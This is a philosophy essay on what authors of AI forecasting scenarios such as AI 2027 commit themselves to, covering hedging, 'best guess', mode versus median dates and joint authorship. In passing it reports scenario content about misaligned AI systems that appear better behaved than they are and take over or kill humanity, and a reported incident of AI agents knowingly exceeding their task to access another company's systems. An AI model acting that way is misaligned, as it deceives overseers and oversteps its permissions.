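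Some philosophers think it is insincere to assert a theory one endorses but may not believe. Fleisher replies in *A Defense of Endorsement* that it is not, because it deceives nobody. Even within universities, not everyone accepts the practice, and Buckwalter argues in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing* that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. Fleisher's reply is plausible for a seminar, where everyone knows that speakers may not believe the theories they defend. But this scenario's readers included journalists and, by his own account, the vice president of the United States, and few of them could be expected to know that convention. Authors who merely endorsed their story would have to tell such readers so, but these authors called it their best guess.

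### Lying, challenging and retracting

The three tests give fairly clear answers here, at least compared with historical novels.

Suppose the authors had privately expected AI progress to stall for decades and wrote the scenario to frighten people. The introduction would then contain a lie, because "this is our best guess" is an assertion about what they think. Inventing OpenBrain would not be a lie, since they say openly that it is fictional and that they didn't want to single out a real company. The lie would be about their opinions rather than the events of 2027, but it would still wrong readers who relied on those opinions.

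Readers can fairly ask the authors why they believe their forecast, and the authors evidently expected this, since they published their research alongside the story. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, challenged them this way when he told Roose that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The authors can dispute that, but they can't reply that a story needs no evidence. As with Mantel, they can invent some details, such as the name OpenBrain, but they need reasons for saying that AI systems learn to do AI research in 2027 and not in 2040.

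Simion (2022) argues that a person may conjecture something only if she knows that she has some warrant for it, though not enough to justify believing it. Scenario writers who called their story a conjecture rather than a prediction would therefore still have to give some grounds for it.

Retraction is less straightforward. If an event in the story fails to happen, the authors don't have to rewrite the page, because it records what they expected in April 2025. But they can't go on telling people to expect the event. Cariani suggests recognising a prediction by imagining a voiceover that says afterwards, "That prediction turned out to be wrong." The line would sound natural over a scene from *AI 2027* but strange over one from *Wolf Hall*, even if Mantel had got the date wrong.

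Fuentes, in *Predictive Illocutions and Conversational Scores*, compares predictions with bets, which seems to me the most useful way to think about failed predictions. Someone who asserts a claim tries to add it to what everyone in the conversation accepts, while a predictor only puts it on record that she made the prediction. Someone who loses a bet has to admit that she lost, but she needn't apologise for having made the bet, and withdrawing it wouldn't make things right. Kokotajlo seems to accept these terms. He told jasmi.news that 2027 would be a mess, because the team would have got some things right and some wrong, and a lot of people would criticise them for what they got wrong. He also suggested that many experts avoid writing scenarios because nobody can hold them to thoughts they never wrote down.

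### Taking credit for the hits

*AI 2027* cites Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting, which is a further reason to hold its authors to their predictions. In August 2021 he published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to the introduction to *AI 2027*, he foresaw four things more than a year before ChatGPT appeared: AI models that reason step by step in words, the use of more computing power while a model is answering, sweeping American export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million. *AI 2027* says that the 2021 scenario got many things wrong but was "surprisingly successful" overall, and it lists previous forecasting successes among what informed the new one.

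Crediting Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario with anticipating the export controls only makes sense if its sentences were predictions. A novelist might happen to invent a shipwreck that closely resembles a later one, but her readers wouldn't ask her which ship would sink next, because she hadn't been trying to predict one. If Kokotajlo deserves the credit, it is because he was trying to say what would happen and was right. He was also trying to do this in the passages where he was wrong, so they count against him. *AI 2027* is the same kind of document, largely from the same person, and its authors recommend it partly on the strength of the earlier one, so they can't call it a forecast where it is right and a story where it is wrong.

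Benton and Turri's general principle is that people who make stronger claims earn more credit if they are right and risk more. There is also a practical reason for this. Suppose a writer makes a hundred guesses at random and ten come true. If she may list the ten and call the rest fiction, she'll have an impressive record however bad she is at forecasting. Readers can judge a forecaster by her record only if it includes her misses. In their introduction, the scenario's authors name four hits from 2021 and none of the "many things" that went wrong, so readers can't work out from that paragraph how often they were right.

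Forecasters can answer for their misses without being ashamed of them. If a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance and seven in ten of them happen, she is doing what she should, but she has to count the other three to show it.

The best reply is that an author can claim credit for only part of a story. Kokotajlo could say that his 2021 story showed that his *method* was good. He followed the field closely, learned the relevant trends, and asked year by year how people would react to them. Or he could claim credit only for the broad themes, since he might have foreseen that the United States would restrict chip exports without having any view about the month. In that case he also answers for the themes of *AI 2027*, but not for whether a particular protest in Washington takes place. This fits what he told Sun about expecting broad similarities. He was modest about the 2021 story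 as well, saying that dozens of people could have written something equally accurate, and that in a sense he was only putting into words what experts already thought.

I think the reply rightly limits what the authors must answer for, but they can't choose those limits afterwards. A long scenario has many themes, and a few are bound to look good in hindsight, so the authors deserve much more credit if they say beforehand which ones they mean. If they get credit for broad similarities when AI systems speed up AI research, they should also lose credit if that doesn't happen. One miss is weak evidence against a method, but a run of misses should make people trust it less.

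If the authors defended only the themes of their story, they would also lose the main advantage they claim for scenarios. They write in the introduction that they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible because "claims about the future are often frustratingly vague". Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when two people write scenarios with specific dates, each has made a falsifiable prediction, and they can find where their stories diverge and see who was right. He can't claim this benefit and also say that the dates don't count. He could say that some dates count for less than others, and the team does say that it is more confident about events up to the end of 2026 than about later ones.

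### "It's fiction" as an excuse and as an accusation

Roose described the scenario as "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" that uses its authors' best guesses as plot points. He meant this kindly, and a sympathetic reader could use the description to excuse the authors if those guesses prove wrong, since people don't usually check fiction for accuracy.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus uses nearly the same description as a criticism. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and says that its authors crafted it to look like science, with interactive graphs and citations. He thinks it is very effective as fiction, but objects that it uses storytelling where it should give evidence. Each new AI system in the story is far more capable than the last, and he finds no real account of how anyone builds it. At one point, a scene in which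 the president's advisers hear about a new system takes the place of an explanation of how it works. He says this is fine in science fiction, where the audience suspends disbelief, but weak as forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him with the piece and pointed out some of the storytelling techniques.

The complaint about storytelling is fair, because a scene can make an event feel explained when the author has only said that it happens. It is also a common challenge to forecasters. Marcus faults the authors for not reckoning with the long history of broken promises in AI, and calls this inexcusable in a team that presents itself as forecasters. He would have no reason to make that criticism if he thought they had only written a thriller. He also calls one of the research appendices thoughtful, though he doesn't think it supports the story very strongly.

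Marcus's probability argument is less convincing. He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely developments, gives each a 1-in-20 chance, treats them as independent for simplicity, and multiplies to get about 4 in 100 billion. But the developments are not independent. Superhuman programmers, for instance, would make several later steps more likely. A very detailed story will also have a tiny probability even if it is the best available forecast. Kokotajlo agrees that this one's probability is tiny, so the argument works only against someone who claims that everything in the story will happen. Marcus's simpler point, that a delay in one step delays everything after it, is a stronger objection to the scenario's dates.

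The linguist Emily Bender (2025) goes further in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, calling the scenario fan fiction, meaning a story that borrows a world somebody else has invented. She says this world comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded writers, and that the story makes sense only to readers who already know it. She says fan fiction can be excellent. She had been calling the scenario "bad fan fiction", but decided that as an outsider to the fandom she couldn't judge its quality, and settled on "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" that masquerades as science or serious policy advice.

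Bender objects to the scenario because its authors passed it off as non-fiction. Readers were angry with James Frey for the same sort of reason. She says the scenario would be somewhat less of a problem if they had presented it as a derivative work. Her charge therefore presupposes that they claimed to be telling the truth about the future.

Calling a scenario fiction is not a criticism when nobody presents it as a prediction. On the podcast, Kevin Frazier called the invitation to write rival scenarios an "invitation for fanfiction" and meant it as praise. Kokotajlo himself urged Sun's listeners to take his story, change the part they disagreed with, and write their own little fan fiction from there.

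The word "dishonest" is probably unfair. It implies that the authors knew they weren't really forecasting, and Bender doesn't show that they did. Sun thought that putting dates on predictions suggested sincerity, since people who do it will look foolish if they are wrong. Marcus comes closer to questioning the authors' sincerity, because he suspects that they chose the story to make one nightmare vivid, not because they had analyzed the possibilities and found it the most likely. They say that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They also didn't hide that they drew on other people's ideas. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that people inside and outside the AI companies had been discussing those ideas for years.

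If Bender means instead that the authors presented *AI 2027* as a serious forecast without adequate grounds, she may or may not be right, but "fiction" isn't quite the word, because a poorly supported forecast is still a forecast. Calling it fiction makes the fault sound worse, but it also suggests a defence that the authors haven't used and couldn't use without embarrassment. If they said in 2028 that it had only ever been a story, they would be admitting what Bender accused them of.

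## Which parts of a scenario do its authors stand behind?

Authors who want credit for a story's main themes, but not for every protest in it, have to say which themes they mean. *AI 2027* mostly left readers to work this out. The fullest answer so far is in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. The host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland whether readers should have taken the story as an outcome the team found plausible, the one they found most likely, or the median one.

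Lifland said the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the most important points. He named the timing, how far governments would get involved, and misalignment, which means AI systems having goals their makers didn't intend. The team then had to fill in many details they knew were unlikely. In the race ending, for example, the AI systems come to want, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose. The team had written out several hypotheses about what such systems might want and used the one they thought most likely, which Lifland recalled they gave a chance of "maybe 10% or 20%".

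So the authors thought that this part of their best guess was probably false. They could still honestly predict it, just as someone can pick Spain to win the World Cup while thinking another team will probably win. They also gave reasons for it, unlike the name OpenBrain, by publishing their list of hypotheses as a supplement. But the story describes the goals, the company and the government's behaviour in the same present tense, so readers can't tell from the wording how far the authors stand behind each one.

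The research supplements help less with this than one might expect, because they relate to the story in different ways. According to Lifland, the team forecast much of the computing power early and more or less copied the results into the story. They forecast the dates later, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those later forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones, but mainly they explained the team's reasoning. The choice of 2027 therefore largely preceded the date forecasts rather than resulting from them.

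### Likely steps, unlikely stories

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and its author thinks each is 80% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. It falls to about 51% for the first three, 33% for the first five, and 11% for all ten. The full scenario is therefore unlikely, even though its author thought each step likely given the ones before it.

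This closely resembles the preface paradox, which D. C. Makinson described in 1965. An author believes each statement in her long book, but sensibly writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. Makinson asked whether she is being rational. This isn't much of a paradox for a scenario writer who deals in probabilities, because she can stand behind each step, given the steps before it, and still say that she doesn't expect the whole scenario to happen.

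If the third step fails, she was wrong about that step, but the seven after it remain untested, because she only said what would follow if the world got that far. The steps that do get tested still count toward her record. Some later steps may also happen by another route, so the last event may be a good deal more likely than 11%, which is the chance of the whole path.

Lifland himself raised a less obvious problem with writing down the most likely event at each point. Suppose something really strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who goes month by month will always write that it doesn't happen. But the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so her story leaves out something that is more likely than not to happen. If there are five such possibilities, each independent and each with its own 3% monthly chance, the chance that two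 years pass without any of them is under 3%.

Including the strange event makes the story less likely, though, because the event has to happen in a particular month. The chance that it happens in the ninth month and at no other time is about 1.5%, while the chance that it never happens is 48%. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but nobody should expect to see it. An author can aim for the most likely story or for a typical one, and the two can look very different.

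"Best guess" could mean either, and Lifland admitted the team never worked out exactly what they were aiming for. They wanted as much detail as they could include while staying plausible, and they tried to avoid a future that was too normal. Looking back, he thought they probably should have included more strange events, though he noted that critics could have singled out each one.

An invented surprise is a bit like Sidney's John of the Stile. The author doesn't expect this particular scandal or attack, but she does expect something about as disruptive, and she needs an example. She can agree that the scandal is unlikely and still disagree with a reader who thinks nothing of the sort will happen in those years. It would help readers if she told them which events are examples.

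### Why the year was 2027

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is the scenario's most prominent claim, and probably the one readers have most often misunderstood. 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year when the team began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Scott Alexander told readers this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying.

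A forecaster's modal year, the single most likely one, can come well before her median. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over the decades after that. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, since an invention can't arrive before today but can arrive very late. If she calls her scenario "2027", she has picked the most likely year, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that the invention won't arrive that year.

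Alexander gave yet another reading of the date. He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that the team saw about one chance in five of things going at least that fast. Someone who believes this has good reason to worry about 2027 but doesn't expect the events to happen that year. Many people took the title to mean that the authors did.

In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the foreword to make it clearer that they had never been confident of the 2027 date, but the misunderstanding continued. Early in January 2026, after the team had released a new forecasting model, the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several other outlets followed. *Inc.* reported that the expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, which was wrong even about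 the story, where the AI systems don't kill people off until 2030.

Later that month the AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some articles implied the authors had been confident of 2027, and that others compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind. Even if the imaginary forecaster above doesn't change her mind at all, a newspaper that compares her old modal year, 2027, with her current median, 2029, will report a delay of two years. The new figure in the real articles was the date the project's model gives when every input is set to its median value, which can differ significantly from the median of the model's forecasts.

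The complaint is correct, but the headline about a delay had some basis. By the project's own record, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported a delay but were mostly wrong about the original forecasts.

I think the authors deserve part of the blame for this. They conceded that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new modes very prominently, and a number in a title reaches many people who never see a footnote. But Alexander had explained the difference between mode and median when the scenario came out, so they didn't make it up later to excuse a failing forecast. They also tried to get the record corrected. One of them said, under a forum copy of the clarification, that they had written to each of the publications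 and that the only one to answer denied there was anything wrong with its article.

### Whose best guess is it?

Four newspapers also made a more understandable mistake when they attributed the default forecast on the project's website to Kokotajlo. The forecast used Lifland's numbers, and the site said so, but people reading about "the AI 2027 authors" naturally assume that the authors agree.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the date. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of that draft, with a little help from Kokotajlo, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, which was about eleven years earlier than his own. By the time the scenario came out, their medians were three years apart, but both were still later than the year in the title,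 and so was Alexander's.

The year 2027 was earlier than all their medians, so "our best guess" can't mean the year by which each of them thought it as likely as not. It can't be a compromise between their medians either. When a village committee says that a new hall will cost £400,000, the treasurer may privately think £450,000 and the chairman £350,000, and nobody has lied, because people know how committees arrive at figures. But a reader who took 2027 for this kind of average would be badly misled.

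The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the *author*, who chooses the words, from the *principal*, whose position the words express. When a president gives a speech, the speechwriter is the author and the president is the principal. Alexander chose many of the words of *AI 2027*, but he wrote that he couldn't take credit for the forecast itself. Kokotajlo was the main principal for the date. The principal for the computing and security forecasts was largely Romeo Dean, who worked on them part-time. Kokotajlo was mostly responsible for the overall vision, and he, Lifland and Thomas Larsen all worked on nearly everything in the story.

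When Kokotajlo announced *AI 2027*, he recalled writing his 2021 scenario alone and added that "this time I have a team with me". *AI 2027* has five authors, but they agreed to tell one man's version of the timing. Their agreement supports the date much less than five separate estimates would, though readers may have thought the extra names made it more reliable.

Lifland said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. All of them can be held to that claim, though it's weaker than Kokotajlo's. When Filan asked about the slowdown ending, Lifland said that the team would put different probabilities on it, but that all of them would at least agree that the people in that ending couldn't be very confident that things would go well. Fleisher's notion of endorsement fits a co-author like Lifland better than it fits Kokotajlo, because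 Lifland could defend the 2027 story as worth taking seriously while expecting something slower.

The simplest way to make a joint text clearer about this is for each author to sign his own numbers, which the project now does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), each author weighted the forecasting methods separately. The same update, from August, estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, an event that the story places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028. By grading the scenario this way, the authors accept responsibility for whether its dates prove right, even though only one of them picked the year.

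### Standing by the ending but not the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anybody builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. The middle of the book tells a story about how this might happen, with an invented company and an AI called Sable. They claim to know roughly how things will end, but they don't claim that events will follow this story, since they think nobody can foresee how events will get there.

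Authors can consistently stand behind a scenario's ending while doubting the story that leads to it. Suppose there are twenty different routes to a disaster, only one of which can happen, and each has a 4% chance. Any story that follows one of them is almost certainly false, but the disaster is 80% likely. Similarly, someone who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move.

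To be sure of the ending, though, an author needs a reason that holds whichever route the world takes. In chess, the champion's record of beating thousands of people is such a reason. Nobody has a record of games against superintelligent machines, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on general arguments about what such machines would want and be able to do. A reader who disputes those arguments challenges their forecast more effectively than one who objects that Sable's plan would have failed at some point, because they never vouched for the plan. For the same reason, it won't count against them if no company like Sable's ever appears, or much in their favor if one does.

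*AI 2027* has a smaller version of the same division. In the race ending, a biological weapon kills nearly everybody. Lifland said that the team chose that mechanism for the story, but thought the outcome was overdetermined once misaligned AI systems were running everything. So he stands by the claim that people wouldn't survive under those conditions, but not by the weapon specifically. The difference is that the authors also stand by much of the path to that outcome, including the growing use of AI to do AI research, which readers can check against events.

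### Recommending a future

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, made it harder for readers to tell which parts its authors stand behind. It came out on 9 July 2026 with six listed authors and the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the United States and China make a mutually verifiable deal to prevent a runaway race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after years of slower and more open research.

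Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, so the chance of getting Plan A and avoiding catastrophe is about 4–17%.

A recommendation isn't wrong just because people are unlikely to follow it. Doctors tell people to quit smoking, knowing that most won't. Kokotajlo argued similarly in Axios' *First look* that it's still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. But 5–20% is also close to the chance the team gave the AI systems' goals in *AI 2027*. They included those goals because they couldn't think of anything likelier, whereas they included the deal because they want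 it to happen. A reader therefore can't tell from the probability alone whether they are making a guess or a recommendation.

People who recommend a plan should be able to say why it would be good and whether it would work, but it doesn't matter much if the plan never happens. Plan A makes factual claims about whether it would work, and these could be shown to be wrong. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it says that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that the hardware for checking would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the hardware really added 40%, that claim would have to be withdrawn, whatever the two governments decided.

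It is harder to tell what the authors endorse in the rest of the story. By 2036 or 2037, for example, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the authors may want that or merely expect it to follow from the deal. A consultant whom the project had paid to criticise drafts objected to this ambiguity when the scenario came out. He said that the scenario was an optimistic mixture of forecast and recommendations, and that readers couldn't tell what the authors desired from what they had included for realism. His main example was the handover of control to AI systems in the year of the title, which could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or one that they thought people could be persuaded to aim for. He preferred a much slower handover, and he had advised them to remove every date after the deal.

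I think he is right, and the objection is more serious than the one about modes and medians. Someone who misreads a forecast of 2027 gets a date wrong, but someone who misreads Plan A may think that six researchers on AI risk favour handing the world to machines by 2040, when perhaps they only doubt that governments would hold out any longer. One reader replied that the supplements discuss how plausible and desirable the policies are. That helps people who open them, but the question still comes up on nearly every page of the story.

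Kokotajlo clarified some of this when Luisa Rodriguez asked him about life in 2037. He said that people in the scenario are very well off materially, partly because the plan includes a dividend that pays them once they have lost their jobs. He switched to prediction for social life, expecting massive disruption, "some good, some bad". He then gave his all-things-considered view that we won't solve these problems in time, which readers couldn't have learned from the story because it goes fairly well.

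### In his own voice

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The hearing was mainly about an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Kokotajlo's five-minute opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), mentions neither of the scenarios, but it covers much of the same ground as *AI 2027*, including the race between companies, the automation of AI research, and AI systems that look better behaved than they are.

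He told the senators that AI companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process, and went on: "my team and I think it could happen any year now". Then he gave his own estimate, saying that he "personally would guess" there was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. In two sentences he had separated what the group thought from what he thought, and had said that his number was a median. The scenario took a note in its foreword and a blog post to do that. (The estimate isn't directly comparable with his January median of December 2030, because that was for AI that outdoes top human experts generally, and this one is for automating AI research.)

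He also made clear when he was supposing, worrying or recommending. He began his description of people supervising a company staffed entirely by AI, as a board of directors does, with "if the big AI companies automate AI research". In a scenario, the reader has to supply that "if". He said "I fear" when he described AI systems misbehaving in a year or two without anyone noticing until too late. He introduced his two requests as policy recommendations. He wanted the companies to be much more open and to devote less of their computing power to AI research, perhaps 10% instead of the current share, which he estimated at about half.

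Senators could hold him to nearly all of this. He said flatly that the agents at Hugging Face had known they were exceeding their task, so he would have to withdraw that statement if an investigation found that they hadn't. If companies haven't automated AI research by the end of 2028, he won't have to withdraw anything, but he will have another miss on his record. He also claimed a correct prediction. Researchers can often follow what AI systems are doing by reading their written reasoning, and he said that this period seemed to be ending, "as I predicted it would". The statement also contains some invention, which no senator will have taken as fact. He compared the outside investigators whom OpenAI let in for six days to people invited to Jurassic Park to look into one death and forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

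The statement goes from companies automating their research to a "recipe for disaster" in a few minutes, without the month-by-month account of who does what. Lifland hoped that people who doubted *AI 2027* would find the step they disagreed with, but a senator who doubted Kokotajlo's conclusion would have to ask him for the steps.

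## What does "one plausible path" commit an author to?

Kokotajlo gave the senators a percentage and a date, but many scenario authors describe their scenarios only as plausible. "One plausible path" sounds modest and sensible, but readers can't tell from it how likely the authors think the path is, or what they would have to retract if events went differently.

### The same answer with less behind it

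Suppose a friend who missed a lecture asks you what it was about. You could say "The talk was about ethics" or "I believe the talk was about ethics". Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle use a similar pair of replies in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief* to show what a hedge does. Both replies give your friend the same answer, but the second commits you to it less strongly.

In *Hedged testimony*, Van Elswyk explains the difference by what speakers signal about themselves. Someone who makes a plain statement signals that she knows it. Adding "I think", "probably" or "it's possible" replaces that signal with a weaker one. He proposes a single rule for all these cases, that you should make a statement only if you are in the position you signal. For a plain statement, this amounts to Williamson's rule that you should assert only what you know. To say "I guess it was about ethics", you only have to be guessing.

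Under the rule, people can blame a speaker who hedges only if she wasn't in the position she signalled. Someone who says "Probably it was about ethics" is at fault if her evidence didn't make that probable, but not merely because the talk turns out to have been about tax. The rule also limits the listener, who may not take up a stronger position than the speaker's on her word alone. If a colleague tells you it's possible that the talk was about ethics, that doesn't entitle you to believe that it was.

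The same limit applies when you pass her statement on. If your colleague said only that the talk was possibly about ethics and you tell somebody flatly that it was, you have to defend the added confidence yourself. An investor who reads "one plausible path" and tells her clients that a crash is coming has to do the same. You may, however, pass on a weaker claim than the author made. Manuel did this when he posted a link to *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum and called it the best-researched report he knew of on a "plausible" risk scenario, although its authors had called it their best guess.

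People often have something worth saying that they don't know for certain. Without hedges, van Elswyk points out, they would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. Honest hedging needn't make a speaker less credible, either. He cites experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2007), in which participants found speakers who had been wrong more believable if they had sounded hesitant than if they had sounded sure.

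### Hedges that only protect the speaker

On this account, people developed hedges because hedges warn listeners how much risk they take in believing something. McCready (2015) proposed instead that a hedge protects the speaker's reputation, so that it doesn't change whether she is right or wrong. Van Elswyk replies that such hedges wouldn't benefit listeners. If they thought a speaker had hedged only to escape blame, they would have some reason to suspect her of deceiving them, and so not to rely on her at all. He contrasts hedges with openings such as "Don't hold me to this, but". A speaker who begins that way asks listeners not to blame her if she is wrong, but doesn't tell them how good her evidence is.

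He accepts that people hedge to protect themselves. His rule permits this, because someone who knows a thing also thinks it, and so can truthfully say "I think". The rule forbids overstating what you know but allows understating it. Listeners will seldom catch a speaker doing this, since she can always say she had doubts.

Readers are worse off when an author understates her confidence. Suppose an analyst privately thinks a market crash this year is 70% likely, but writes "one plausible path" to avoid looking foolish if it doesn't happen. Her words entitle readers to conclude only that a crash is possible, though she could have given them a much more accurate view. She has also misled them, because choosing a weak word normally implies that she isn't in a position to use a stronger one.

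Readers who know that analysts hedge for protection can correct for it. Van Elswyk allows that if you know from experience that someone says "probably" when she is certain, you can conclude more than she told you. But a reader who assumes every disclaimer is only for protection will think an analyst who meant hers is more certain than she is. Writers who hedge only for protection therefore make honest hedges harder to understand.

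### Will it happen, or could it?

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, show that the same hedging word can be used in two different ways. If somebody has asked who left the party, a speaker who says "Jane probably left the party" is answering "Jane" with less than full commitment, and a listener could object that only Jack left. If somebody has asked who *probably* left, the speaker is fully committed to a claim about probabilities, and a listener could object that Jane's leaving was highly improbable.

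Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* offers a test for telling a weak commitment to a claim from a full assertion that the claim is possible, which is to put "I don't know, but" in front. Suppose a minister asks a retired general whether the enemy will invade. She can sensibly reply, "I don't know, but they might." If he asks whether there is any chance of an invasion, she can't reply, "I don't know, but there's a chance", because she would be denying that she knows what she then tells him. When she says "they might", she weakly commits herself to an invasion, or at least leans that way, whereas when she says "there's a chance", she fully asserts that an invasion is possible.

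The two claims can be wrong in different ways. If the general thought an invasion more likely than not and none came, she was mistaken, though she may have had good reasons. If she said only that there was a chance, the quiet year doesn't bear on whether she was right. But she still needed to know that there was a chance, and her cautious wording doesn't excuse her if there wasn't.

An author who writes "This is one plausible path" is usually making the second kind of claim. She doesn't say "I think", so she is asserting that the path is plausible, and readers may ask her how she knows. *AI 2027* is less clear. Its authors ask "What might that look like?" about the arrival of superhuman AI, and say they wrote the scenario to answer that question. That alone would commit them only to the claim that the scenario might happen. But they also call it a "best guess" and say they were aiming for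 accurate prediction, which weakly commits them to the claim that something like it will happen.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hedged assertion is an assertion. If you should assert only what you know, someone who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" seems to break the rule. Yet she has done nothing wrong, because she is as unsure as she said she was. People who accept the rule therefore tend to classify her statement as a different act, such as guessing. Benton and van Elswyk admit that this may require about as many kinds of act as there are degrees of confidence. McKinnon (2015) treats all these statements as assertions of different strengths, and requires only that the speaker have good enough reasons for the occasion. But that makes it hard to see what speakers protect themselves against by hedging.

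Goldberg (2015) thinks the standard for assertion is normally knowledge but varies with what the people in a conversation need. When they need a great deal, a speaker who can offer only a hedged statement would fall short of the standard. Goldberg has suggested counting that statement as an assertion by courtesy, since the speaker is trying to help. Benton and van Elswyk answer that a speaker who admits to breaking a rule may be helping people but is still breaking it.

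Whether a hedged statement is an assertion matters less for scenarios than it might seem to. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk says it isn't one, but he still treats it as testimony because the speaker stands behind it to the degree she has indicated. So experts who write a hedged scenario may vouch for something even if they assert nothing.

### Four meanings of "plausible"

People use "plausible" to make at least four different claims, so how much an author commits to by calling a story plausible depends on which one she means.

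She may mean only that nothing we know rules the story out. Linguists usually treat "It is possible that the city falls" as true if the city falls in at least one of the ways the world might be that fit a body of evidence. If the city is still standing at the end of 2027, that doesn't show she was wrong, because she never denied that it might stand. She would have been right even if the chance of its falling had been one in a million. She could also publish a scenario in which the city holds out, and a thousand more that contradict both, and correctly call them all plausible.

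An author who calls her scenario "one plausible path" can be refuted only by showing that it contradicts something already known when she wrote it. For example, the invaders may have had no ships, or a factory that opens within four months in the story may take four years to build. A careful author will have checked for such things, so in practice her claim is almost impossible to refute. An expert's failure to find contradictions is some evidence that the event is possible, but thousands of other stories would pass the same check. Readers should stop treating the event as impossible, and they may notice a danger they had overlooked, but they don't yet have a reason to expect it.

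A stronger claim is that the story has a real chance of happening, say at least 5%. One year without the events in the story is weak evidence against this claim too, but a long run of such years would be strong evidence. If an author gave a hundred unrelated events at least a 5% chance each, the chance of none of them happening would be under 1%. Most authors publish one or two scenarios, so readers have to test the reasons given for them instead, for instance by asking how often similar things have happened. The claim also has to be about the story's outline, not its exact details. Readers who accept it should take the possibility into account and perhaps insure against it, but not plan as if the story will happen.

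An author may instead mean that the path is among the most likely. This is a comparison, so a critic can refute it by describing many similarly detailed paths that were more likely on the evidence the author had. A path can be among the most likely and still be improbable, just as Spain can be the World Cup favourite and still probably lose. Readers can sensibly start with this path and ask how others would differ, but they shouldn't tell anyone that it will probably happen.

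Finally, she may mean that the story is worth preparing for, which depends on the costs as well as how likely it is. Suppose a flood has a 2% chance of happening and would do £10 million of damage, and a £100,000 barrier would prevent it. On average the barrier saves £200,000, so it's worth building. If the chance were 0.5%, it would save only £50,000 and wouldn't be worth building. The author is wrong if the chance or the damage is much smaller than she supposed, or if the preparations would cost too much or wouldn't work. Readers can build the barrier without expecting a flood, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

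Problems arise when an author moves between these meanings. If she urges a government to spend money because of her scenario, the scenario has to be worth preparing for. If a critic then says it's too unlikely, and she answers that she only called it plausible, meaning that nobody can rule it out, she has retreated to a claim that is nearly certain to be true but gives the government no reason to spend anything.

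The word "plausible" becomes more informative when an author attaches it to a quantity. In a note within the story, *AI 2027* gives a median guess of roughly a year for AI systems to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at every task. The note describes a pace up to about five times faster or slower as "plausible", which would mean anything from ten weeks to five years. It gives no probability for this range, but readers could fairly call the range wrong if the change took fifteen years.

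### What the usual labels promise

Calling a path a "best guess" comes closest to claiming that it is among the most likely, and it implies that the authors considered others. Marsili observes in *The definition of assertion* that it is odd to ask someone who has only guessed whether her guess is true. Critics of a best guess should therefore attack its grounds, as Marcus and Farhadi largely did.

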